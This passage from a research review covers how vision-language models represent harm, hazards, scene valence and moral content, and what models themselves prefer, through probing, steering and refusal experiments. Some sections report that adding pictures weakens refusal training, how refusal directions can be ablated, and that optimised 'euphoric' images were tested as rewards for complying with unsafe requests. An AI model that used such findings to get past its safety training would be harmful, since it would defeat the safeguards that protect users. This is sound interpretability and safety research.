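| InternLM-XComposer2 | 95% | 42% | 93% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |
| CogVLM | 90% | 43% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 61% | 14% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL | 53% | 36% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45% | 52% | 85% |

Five of the eight models recognised at least 90% of the pictures but judged many of them safe. The gap was widest for deception, where LLaVA-7B recognised 96% of the pictures and judged 8% of them unsafe, compared with 96% of the same concepts in words. In one example, LLaVA-7B described a person using a laptop and overlooked the insult that made the picture one of cyberbullying. (Scenes that are bad only because of how their parts combine are the subject of the next section.)

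The recognition scores probably overstate what the models detect unprompted, because the right answer was among the options. Matching a picture to the word "cyberbullying" is easier than identifying cyberbullying when someone asks about social media. The scores also exclude the third of responses that did not choose a valid option, often because the model refused to answer.

The scores for words are also flawed because every concept was unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%. Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe" too. In a further test with three of the models, they asked about acceptable settings for showing the concepts, such as a documentary about extremist symbols. LLaVA-7B accepted only 6.5% of these uses when the question named the concept. Its 95% in the main test therefore reflects a strong tendency to object to certain words as well as an ability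 to judge harm.

The wording of the question also affected how LLaVA-7B judged pictures. It judged 37% of them unsafe when the question was general, but 74% when the question described an acceptable use. A likely reason is that the descriptions contained words such as "extremist". The model evidently got enough information from the pictures to recognise what they showed, but its verdict depended heavily on the text. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

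### The activation-shift hypothesis

One explanation for such gaps is that developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they connect it to an image encoder. If adding a picture moves the activations into a different region of activation space, this safety training may not carry over to inputs with pictures.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, proposed this after comparing the same malicious questions with and without a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 1.9% of the questions in text alone and to 61.5% when a harmless picture accompanied them. PCA showed two clearly separate groups of activations, one for text and one for inputs with pictures. As a defence, the researchers estimated the shift with a meaningless image and reversed it:

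$$h^{*} = h_{\text{picture}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless}})$$

This reduced the unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the model's score on a science test fell only from 68.0 to 66.1.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, made the hypothesis more specific. They argued that the shift has a component along $s$, the model's direction from unsafe to safe in text, and that this component is the part that matters for safety. Removing only that component should restore the model's caution without losing information about what the picture shows.

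To test for this shift, Zou and colleagues trained a safety probe on text inputs, with a caption in place of each picture, and then applied it to inputs with the pictures. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%. The probe classified about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. The more closely the picture's shift aligned with $s$, the more often the models answered harmful requests.

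But a shift alone can't explain all of this. Suppose harmful requests in text average −2 on the safety axis and harmless ones +2, with the cut-off at 0. If a picture adds 3 to everything, the averages become +1 and +5, so the old probe classifies nearly everything as safe. The gap between them is still 4, though, so a new probe trained on inputs with pictures would separate them as well as before. When Zou and colleagues trained such a probe, it was right only about 65% of the time. The picture must also have made harmful and harmless inputs harder to tell apart, at least along a single direction. Zheng and colleagues got much better results for individual heads, some of them also in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests that this effect depends on the test data or on where in the model one looks.

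More recent work supports part of the hypothesis. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions from text also improve safety on images and video, but can make models refuse safe inputs because the activations for text and pictures occupy different regions. Re-centring the activations removed most of these refusals.

Newer models, though, refuse plainly harmful requests almost as often with a picture as without one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 92.6% of such requests in text alone, 92.5% with a blank image and 90.9% with a harmful one. The study used requests that models tend to refuse in text, so borderline requests might show a larger effect. Even so, the large difference in LLaVA-1.5 seems to reflect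 how developers trained early VLMs more than anything inherent in adding pictures.

### Do text and pictures share a path to refusal?

Li and colleagues also used harmful text to look for neurons that contribute to refusals, and found 48 to 130 per model. They then tested these neurons on harmful pictures, paired with a neutral question that asked for the steps of the activity shown. The models refused about 65% of these prompts on average, and the neurons found with text accounted for about 20 of those 65 percentage points. Text and pictures therefore share part of the path to refusal. The same search using pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and their effects didn't carry over to new pictures.

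Li and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful text depend on about five directions and refusals of harmful pictures on at least 50. Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't support such a sharp contrast. For pictures, removing the single best direction changed refusals by 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for a random direction. Removing the best 50 changed them by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for 25 points and 50 directions for 28. For text, removing even 100 directions changed refusals by only 7 points, which is too little to show how many directions matter. So in this model, one direction may account for most of the effect for pictures, although it need not be the one that matters for text.

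### Harm in the scene or readiness to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in language models (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model represent harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless, as in the table's row about identifying a stranger.

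Other studies partly confirm this separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages had cosines of 0.90 to 0.95 with one another. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. When he tried to reproduce the steering result, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5 14B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the effect disappeared in a more careful comparison with random directions.

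Refusals also depend on different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between pairs of matched requests along only a set of moral directions, and measured how much of the effect of a full swap remained. In OLMo 3, 66% remained for moral judgement but only 24% for refusal, which suggests that refusal uses a narrow signal for harm. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content more broadly. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs and a model that seldom refuses, and the interval for a related measure of the difference includes zero.

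Whether a VLM refuses usually depends more on the request than on the scene. When Li and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B harmful pictures with an unrelated harmless question, it refused 25% of the time. It refused 89% of the time when the question asked neutrally how to perform the activity in the picture, and 98% when the request was openly harmful. The activations follow a similar pattern. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe picture with a harmful and a harmless wording of the same intent. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the harmful wording moved the activations much further towards refusal.

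The picture still has some effect of its own. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2% of harmless questions asked without a picture and 25% of those asked with a harmful picture. *V-DEAL* (2026) finds that harmful content in videos registers in the activations but often produces too weak a refusal signal. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports that the emotional tone of a picture affects a VLM's caution more than the tone of the text. This can be consistent with the result from Li and colleagues, who varied what the user asked for rather than the tone. A gloomy picture might make a model more careful with an ordinary question but matter less than the request when the request is openly harmful.

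A "harm direction" from this research therefore usually measures harm in the request, sometimes mixed with readiness to refuse, while HiddenDetect measures readiness to refuse by design. Both signals can help a monitor catch misuse, but neither is good evidence that a VLM represents harm in the scene, because none of these probes uses a fixed, harmless request and varies only the danger in the picture. A suitable test would be to build a direction from photographs of torn and intact straps, all with the request "Describe this picture", and then check whether that direction also separates harmful sentences from harmless ones.

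The difference may become harder to measure in future models. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse. In a model trained this way, a probe for one direction would tend to pick up the other.

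## Scenes that are bad because of how their parts combine

The danger in the building-site photograph comes from how its parts are arranged, which is a problem for any linear good-bad score. Suppose that a model's activation for a picture were simply the sum of one vector for each thing in it:

$$h(x) \approx h_{\text{worker}} + h_{\text{excavator}} + h_{\text{site}}$$

A score $w \cdot h(x)$ would then be a sum of separate scores, and it would be the same whether the worker stood beside the excavator or fifty metres away. The binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which thing is where, or who did what to whom. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) treats spatial relations as a case of this problem, and cites earlier findings that encoders such as CLIP combine concepts almost by addition. A direction that works well on wounds and beaches could therefore fail on the man under the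 crate.

### The same worker near an excavator and far from it

The harm probes in the last section were not tested with a fixed request and pictures that differ only in how dangerous they are. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) comes close to providing such a test. Zhou used image-editing software to remove all the workers from photographs of construction sites, then made two versions of each photograph by pasting the same worker back in, either near an excavator or far from it. The worker had the same size and appearance in both versions and stood at about the same height in the picture. After Zhou discarded pairs with faults such as a leftover worker or a visible edit, 355 pairs remained.

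Zhou measured distance in units of the excavator's size by dividing the distance between the centres of the worker and the excavator by the square root of the excavator's area in the picture. The median distance was 0.79 for near workers and 2.23 for far ones.

Two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, then had to say whether the visible worker in each picture was inside the excavator's operating zone, or close enough to it, to risk being hit (a struck-by hazard). The question was the same for every picture, and the only allowed answers were HAZARD and SAFE.

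Qwen answered HAZARD for 84.8% of the near pictures but also for 76.1% of the far ones. It got both pictures right in only 47 of the 355 pairs. InternVL answered HAZARD for all 710 pictures. These behavioural results might arise because the models fail to detect the worker or the excavator, fail to represent the distance between them, or represent it but give it too little weight in the answer.

### What the probes read at each stage

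To choose between these explanations, Zhou trained linear probes on activations averaged over all token positions, taken from Qwen's 32 encoder layers, its projector and its 28 language layers. The probes for the presence of a worker or an excavator used a separate set of unedited photographs, and the near-far probe used the 355 pairs.

Zhou divided the pairs into five groups, trained the near-far probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both pictures in a pair were in the same group, so the probe was always tested on scenes it had not been trained on. It also couldn't predict the label from the background alone, because every background appeared once with each label.

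| What separates the pictures in Qwen2.5-VL | AUC |
|---|---|
| Worker present or absent: probe at the projector | 1.000 |
| Excavator present or absent: probe at encoder layer 27 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far: best probe in the image encoder | about 0.70 |
| Worker near or far: probe at language layer 21 | 0.82 |
| Worker near or far: the model's own HAZARD score | 0.68 |

The objects can be read almost perfectly before the language model begins, while the relation between them becomes clearer inside it. Chandhok and colleagues found the same pattern for spatial relations. At layer 21, the near-far probe was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for Qwen's answers. For InternVL, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's answers 50%. Zhou picked layer 21 because it scored best on the same pairs, which may inflate the result slightly.

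So the models carry information about distance that their answers mostly don't reflect. It is less clear that they represent the *relation*, because a probe trained on near-far labels could learn to compare two positions that the model never compares. *CueClash* (2026), which tests VLMs on the three-dimensional layout of scenes, gives some reason to suspect this. The models' activations preserved the layout much better than their answers did, but they held only about as much information as exact measurements of the picture would provide. Depth was already readable where the picture enters the language model, with an $R^{2}$ of 0.86. A probe for a relation may therefore show little more than that the model has kept the information needed to work it out.

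Zhou's probe could also have used a shortcut. If excavators tend to be near the middle of the picture, a worker far from the excavator tends to be near the edge, and the probe could do well from the worker's position alone.

The near-far probe's failure on unedited photographs adds to these doubts. Zhou tested it on 140 site photographs that each contain a worker and an excavator. In half of them, annotators had marked a worker as inside the machine's operating radius. The worker and excavator probes detected their objects in 96.4% and 100% of the photographs, but the near-far probe had an AUC of 0.521, about chance. Zhou attributes this to the crowded scenes, varied viewpoints and partly hidden workers in real photographs, and to the annotators judging the operating radius rather than distance in the picture. Because the direction failed on this second collection, it can't yet be treated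 as representing "within reach of the machine", let alone danger.

Zhou trained a broader hazard probe on a different set of site photographs. It did better on the same 140 photographs, with an AUC of 0.793, but that figure is probably too high because the training and test sets appear to overlap. The training set included 50 photographs that break the same safety rule, and the test set contained all 70 such photographs in the collection.

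Averaging over positions could also have hidden part of the signal. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) studied how CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA represent spatial relations in text. The activations at the end of the sentence held less information about the relation than a plain list of the sentence's words would, and averaging over all the tokens barely helped. But a probe could identify the relation from the activations at the word that names it. A probe on averaged activations might likewise miss a relation that the model stores at only a few positions in the picture.

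### Why a distant worker still counts as a hazard

Each pair also had a third version, the same scene without any worker. The scores below are the log odds of HAZARD over SAFE at the first word of the answer, so a positive score favours HAZARD:

| Scene | Qwen answers HAZARD | Qwen's score | InternVL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator, no worker | 11.0% | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Worker far from the excavator | 76.1% | 0.69 | 8.03 |
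| Worker near the excavator | 84.8% | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a worker at a distance raises Qwen's score by 1.48, which is enough to change the typical answer from SAFE to HAZARD. Moving the worker into the danger zone adds only 0.62 more. The same two changes raise InternVL's score by 3.26 and 1.03. The worker's presence therefore affects the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL.

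The worker's position has some effect, since the near picture got the higher score in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. But this effect is smaller than that of having both objects in the picture. Even in the quarter of far pictures where the worker was most distant, at least 3.5 excavator sizes away, Qwen answered HAZARD 66.3% of the time.

Zhou concludes that the models have learned to associate workers and excavators with danger, and that this association overrides what they encode about distance. The comparison supports the second claim better than the first, because it measures how much the worker's presence matters but not where the effect comes from. Some effect is reasonable, since nobody can be hit in a scene with no workers. The mistake is that even a distant worker is enough to produce HAZARD, and extra distance does little to reverse it.

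Part of the high scores may come from the prompt rather than the picture. The prompt always includes "struck-by risk" and always lists HAZARD before SAFE, so a preference for the first option or for the more alarming word would raise every score. This bias could explain much of InternVL's score of 4.77 for scenes with nobody in them, but not why Qwen's score rises when a worker appears. When Zhou blanked out all the words that describe the task in Qwen's prompt, the average score for far pictures rose from 1.03 to 4.15 and the difference between near and far almost vanished. Huang's controls for wording and option order would separate this bias from the effect of the scene.

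A model's answers to different questions about the same picture can be only loosely connected. When Zhou asked whether a worker was visible, Qwen answered yes for only 54.6% of the far pictures. So for at least a fifth of the far pictures, Qwen answered HAZARD to one question and "no worker" to another.

### What changing the activations did

Zhou then swapped Qwen's activations at the last prompt position between the near and far pictures, which reversed the difference in their scores at every late layer. This shows that the information has reached that position, as it must to affect the answer, but not where the model computes it. Switching off the eight attention heads whose attention to the picture differed most between near and far reduced the score difference by about 11%, and the far pictures scored as high as before.

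No single part of the model seemed to cause the false alarms. Zhou built a direction from the far pictures that Qwen got wrong and those it got right. A probe distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.795, but steering against the direction raised the share of far pictures that Qwen labeled SAFE by only 0.3 percentage points. The joy vectors at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni were also readable but not useful for steering.

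One intervention did help, in which Zhou steered Qwen towards SAFE only when the near-far probe indicated a distant worker. At the higher of two reported strengths, the share of far pictures that Qwen called SAFE rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of near pictures it called HAZARD fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. Requiring a higher score for HAZARD instead would have raised the SAFE share on far pictures to 35.5%, with the same drop on near ones.

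Zhou presents this as making the model use evidence it already has. But the probe was trained on labels that the model never received, and the probe alone was more accurate (74.6%) than the steered answers (67.5%). The correction would probably not work on ordinary photographs, since the probe is at chance on them. In InternVL, this kind of steering changed no answers.

A good-bad direction may give pictures of excavators and workers a high danger score only because both are present. It could still do well on a test set whose safe pictures lack one or the other. Zhou recommends testing on safe scenes that contain all the ingredients of the hazard, which here means a photograph of the man, the crate and an undamaged strap.

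### Pictures and prompts that are harmful only together

Harm can also come from the combination of a picture and the words that accompany it. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a user with cold hands who shares a photograph of a fire and asks for the warmest spot to put them in. The photograph and the question are harmless on their own, but a model that simply answers the question will tell the user to put their hands in the fire.

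To study how models represent such cases, they crossed two kinds of picture with two kinds of prompt for 167 items. In the terms of the example, the design looks like this:

| | Asks where to put cold hands | Asks something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph of a fire** | Harmful together | Harmless |
| **Photograph without a fire** | Harmless | Harmless |

The four cells are necessary because a direction can single out the harmful combination without representing the combination as such. Suppose the fire adds 2 to a score and the question about cold hands also adds 2. The harmless cells then score 0, 2 and 2, and the harmful one scores 4. A cut-off at 3 separates them perfectly, although the score merely counts ingredients. What shows that the model has combined them is the interaction:

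$$I = s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{picture only}} - s_{\text{prompt only}} + s_{\text{neither}}$$

In this example, $I$ = 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If the harmful cell scored 7 instead, $I$ would be 3, and those 3 points would come from the combination alone.

Lee and colleagues find that their direction contains the signal for the combination but does not isolate it, so a high score can still come partly from the picture or the prompt alone. Directions found by standard methods detected harmful combinations with AUCs of up to 0.99, but this accuracy doesn't rule out that they respond to the picture and the prompt separately. Removing these directions either left the model's refusals in place or made its output incoherent, so there is little evidence that the model relies on them to refuse.

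The same subtraction works for the parts of a single picture. Researchers could make four pictures in which a strap is either torn or sound and a man is either below it or elsewhere, keep the request the same, and compute $I$ for any proposed danger direction. If a direction responds to torn straps and to men, but not to their combination, $I$ would be near zero.

### The setting or the people in it

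A scene's valence can also depend on how its parts combine. Laughter is pleasant and funerals are sad, but people laughing at a funeral could be either touching or offensive. In *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2025) used 48 photographs of groups of people in which the mood of the people and the valence of the setting varied independently. Each of the four combinations had 12 photographs, showing scenes such as happy people at a wedding or children playing in a war zone. Fifty raters scored the valence of the people, the setting and the whole picture.

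The researchers froze image networks that had learned to recognise objects or places, then trained a new final layer to predict valence, using about 22,000 other photographs of people. This amounts to a linear probe on the network's last features. When the people and the setting agreed in valence, the probe's predictions matched the human ratings fairly well. When the people and the setting disagreed, the predictions tended to follow the setting and to correlate negatively with the ratings of the people.

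The negative correlations are expected. The people and the setting in those 24 photographs had opposite valence by design, so any score that follows one must correlate negatively with the other. It is still informative that the scores follow the setting rather than the people, because the training labels described the whole picture. In ordinary photographs the people's mood and the setting usually agree, so a probe trained on them can rely on whichever is easier to decode.

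Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*, report that existing image models for valence rely mostly on the setting, while more advanced models that combine text and vision also partly capture the valence of the interaction between people. Visual areas of the human brain likewise responded to the valence of the setting, and only regions outside them responded to the valence of the people. *Alignment of human behavior, brain, and AI models* describes the same pattern. Basic visual processing is enough to capture the usual associations of objects and places, but not to handle scenes that go against them.

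Models that take in text also tend to be larger and to have trained on more pictures, so language may not explain the difference. Training on human judgments can also help. In *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, models such as CLIP at first attended mostly to the background of social scenes. After training on people's judgments of videos, they attended more to the participants and their actions, and linear probes for valence and intimacy became more accurate.

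A score based on the setting would be the same for the smiling man and the terrified man on the building site, and probably also for a torn strap and an intact one.

### Moral content in the activations

Moral wrongness is the hardest of these properties to judge from a picture, because it can depend on facts the picture doesn't show, such as what a person in it knew. Text can state these facts, which may be one reason probes for moral content have done well on language models. Many of the probing studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five or six kinds, including care and harm, fairness and cheating, and loyalty and betrayal. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a separate probe for each kind, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the kinds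 correspond to clearly separable linear axes.

Image encoders show much less of this structure. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) tested whether CLIP places pictures with similar moral content close together. They used pictures from the database of Crone and colleagues, labelled as showing a virtue, a vice or neither for each of five moral foundations. For each picture, they ranked the others by similarity and checked whether the top-ranked ones shared a moral label with it.

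CLIP's mean average precision on this test was 42.06 out of 100. That score depends on how common the labels are, but two other measures also show that CLIP groups the pictures weakly. Pictures with the same label were only about 5% more similar to each other than pictures with different labels. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate, was 0.013 for virtue, vice and neutral. Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP mostly retrieved other black-and-white photographs.

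To organise pictures by moral content, Condez and colleagues had to add moral labels to the training. A classifier that they had trained on the labelled photographs helped them build a set of 15,000 pictures with captions. They kept CLIP's usual objective and added a second one, which pushes the similarity of a picture and a caption towards a target based on their sets of moral labels, $M_v$ and $M_t$:

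$$\text{target} = 2\,\frac{|M_v \cap M_t|}{|M_v \cup M_t|} - 1$$

The target is 1 if the picture and caption have identical labels and −1 if they have none in common. If the picture is labeled with care and fairness and the caption only with care, they share one label out of two, so the target is 0.

| Model | Retrieval score for pictures | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.06 | 0.013 |
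| CLIP with further training on the same pictures and captions, no moral objective | 43.00 | 0.013 |
| The same, with pictures and captions swapped between items that share moral labels | 53.77 | 0.045 |
| MoralCLIP, best version | 71.68 | 0.107 |

Adding more pictures of moral scenes made almost no difference on its own. The third row fits this conclusion because its swaps depended on the labels, although Condez and colleagues count it as learning without explicit labels. For the handshake, MoralCLIP retrieved pictures of people working together and talking. However, virtue and vice still overlap a great deal (silhouette score 0.107).

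These results show that moral content isn't a major part of how CLIP arranges pictures, though CLIP could still contain the information. The classifier that supplied the labels was itself a CLIP encoder with only its last layer and five small output layers newly trained, so the earlier layers must contain much of what it needed.

The labels are another weak point. When people labelled 200 of the pictures, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) ranged from 0.417 for care to 0.184 for fairness. On a similar scale, the classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.451 for care but only 0.024 for authority. The authority labels are close to noise, so a model trained on them can't learn much about what people consider disrespectful.

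### Moral judgments in the answers

The remaining evidence is behavioural. It concerns what VLMs answer about moral scenes, and it can't show what their activations represent.

For *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of everyday situations in which a speech bubble determines whether the behaviour is acceptable or wrong. The rest of the picture stays the same, so a model can't succeed by judging the setting. GPT-5, the best of the 27 models they list, judged 77.0% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

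To find the cause of the errors, Yan and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions. If a model then answered correctly, they counted its original mistake as a failure of visual understanding, and otherwise as a failure of moral reasoning. Larger models made fewer visual understanding errors, but the share of moral reasoning errors hardly changed. Since the moral difference lies in a line of text, the benchmark tests reading words in context more than recognising a wrong from what people are doing.

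A model can also decide differently when a dilemma is shown as a picture instead of described in text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented the same dilemmas as plain text, as the model's own caption of a picture, and as the picture itself, which included the text of the dilemma. In one set of dilemmas, acting saves some people and sacrifices others. As the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 with plain text. With the picture, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

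The models could read the text in the pictures almost perfectly, and their answers based on captions mostly resembled those based on plain text. So the relevant facts were available from the pictures, as the worker's distance was in Zhou's experiment, but they influenced the decision less. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like people's fast, intuitive thinking, but the models' answers alone can't establish that. The effect also isn't universal, because Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers more consistently across formats, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version.

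Preferences between kinds of people and animals also shrank towards zero when the models saw pictures. Yang and colleagues describe this as a loss of social values. It is clearly a loss when a model stops favouring humans over animals, but less clearly when it stops favouring the poor over the rich.

VLMs can change their moral judgment of a scene even when its moral facts stay the same. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 VLMs with five kinds of manipulation that preserve those facts, and on average these reversed 40.3% of the models' judgments. Text manipulations had the largest effects, and some of them put heavy pressure on the model, so the average overstates how fragile the judgments are in ordinary use. The mildest manipulation, adding a simple icon such as a tick or a cross to the picture, still reversed about 12% of judgments.

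The icons changed fewer than 1% of one early LLaVA model's judgments, but Liu and colleagues attribute this stability to the model's weak vision. The reversals are also a problem for building a moral direction from a model's own judgments of pictures, because roughly one label in eight could depend on an irrelevant detail, such as a tick in the corner.

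## Measures of what the model itself likes and dislikes

The experiments so far concern how good or bad something is, as judged by human raters or by the model itself. What a model would choose for itself may not match these judgements. For example, a message from someone in crisis describes a far worse situation than a request for search-engine spam, but a model might avoid the two about equally. "Liking" here refers only to how the model behaves, whether or not it feels anything.

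### Scores from pairs of experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 56 models. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes its method in *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of this and similar work. Ren and colleagues put two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They also had models choose between images and between audio clips.

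To turn the choices into scores, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each experience an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$:

$$p(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^{2} + \sigma_B^{2}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two experiences have utilities of 1 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first one 92% of the time.

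Only the difference between utilities matters here, so adding 10 to every utility would change none of the predictions. The choices alone therefore can't show whether a low-scoring experience is bad or just less good than the rest. Ren and colleagues used a further technique to locate a zero point that separates positive from negative. These are some of the resulting scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Type of conversation | Score |
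|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection, such as news of a place at medical school | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Producing low-quality search-engine content | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak (tricking the model into breaking its rules) | −1.63 |

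According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Gemini also gave jailbreak attempts a much lower score than learning that a user was being physically abused. Few people would call a jailbreak attempt worse than physical abuse, so these scores can't be measuring how bad a situation is for the people in it. Developers train models heavily to resist jailbreaks, which may explain the order.

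Several other measures partly agree with the scores. Ren and colleagues asked models to rate how happy each conversation had made them from 1 to 7, and across 42 models these ratings correlated with the scores from choices at 0.47 on average. The agreement was stronger in more capable models. They also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models tended to use it more in low-scoring conversations, though this varied a lot between models. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that stated preferences often matched behaviour, but only in some models. In one of its experiments, the answers generally changed when the researchers altered the prompts.

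Ren and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of 12 open models, at the last token of each experience, to predict its utility and spread. The probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So nearly everything that the fitted utilities capture can be read from the activations. But as with the probes for human pleasantness ratings, the activations might only describe the conversation (for example, as a jailbreak attempt), and the probe might have learned which kinds of conversation the model dislikes. Williams points out that Ren and colleagues didn't steer along the probes' directions, which would have helped to tell these possibilities apart.

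### Images optimised to be chosen

Ren and colleagues created 256-by-256-pixel images that a given model would choose over almost anything else. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, the procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in whichever direction makes the model more likely to prefer the image. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best ordinary picture after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5 within 500 steps.

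Ren and colleagues call the resulting images euphorics. People see only coloured noise in them, but the models' descriptions include kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden with a rainbow. Running the same procedure in reverse produced dysphorics, for which the models' descriptions include distorted faces, blood, worms and crawling ants.

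Models ranked 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. They placed the euphorics above 97% to 100% of the texts, including one saying that cancer is cured, and the dysphorics below 99% of the texts, including one in which an asteroid destroys the Earth.

The optimisation used only choices between pairs, but some other measures also changed. With euphorics, self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the share of test conversations without a clearly negative score rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a model shown a dysphoric image answered a question about the future with the single word "grim".

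In another test, a model repeatedly chose between four unlabelled options. One led to euphorics, one to pleasant ordinary pictures, one to unpleasant ordinary pictures and one to dysphorics. Over 100 rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the euphorics 61% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 78% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 82%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Ren and colleagues also offered euphorics as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, but this usually changed compliance by less than 5 percentage points.

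These images work much like adversarial examples, pictures with small, calculated changes that make a network detect something that isn't there. A simple explanation of the results is that the noise makes a model represent kittens and smiling faces, and the model prefers pictures of those things. On this reading, the model would give gloomy answers after a dysphoric image because the noise makes it represent blood and worms.

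That explanation makes the experiment more relevant to how models represent scenes. The optimiser had no information about what people find pleasant, yet the models interpret the images it produced as conventionally pleasant or unpleasant scenes. So for pictures, what a model chooses seems to overlap a good deal with what people enjoy. Researchers could test whether the two share a direction by scoring the euphorics and dysphorics with a valence probe built from ordinary photographs. The result might differ between models, because a euphoric made for one model had little or no effect on another.

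### A probe that follows changes in preference

A probe that detects what a model prefers, and not just what a task is about, should give a different score when the preference changes but the task stays the same. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tests this on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and a Thurstonian model converted its choices among 10,000 tasks into a utility for each task. Gemma liked mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. A linear probe then learned to predict the utilities from activations halfway through the network, recorded while Gemma read one task at a time.

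The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86 on new tasks and at 0.82 when the tasks came from a topic left out of the training data. In the left-out-topic test, the correlation was 0.63 for a probe on the base model and 0.35 for a probe on a small text-embedding model that captures what a task is about. So subject matter explains some of the result, but far from all of it.

The researcher then changed the model's preferences with instructions such as "You hate cheese". On tasks about the named subjects, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices, although the probe had not been trained on these subjects or instructions. The probe also worked when subject and type of task conflicted, as in a mathematics problem about cheese. A finer test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. In 36 of 40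 comparisons, the task matching that interest had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

Longer role-play gave less consistent results:

| Role given to the model | Correlation between the probe's predictions and the role's choices |
|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive | 0.73 |
| Villain | 0.38 |
| Sadist | −0.16 |

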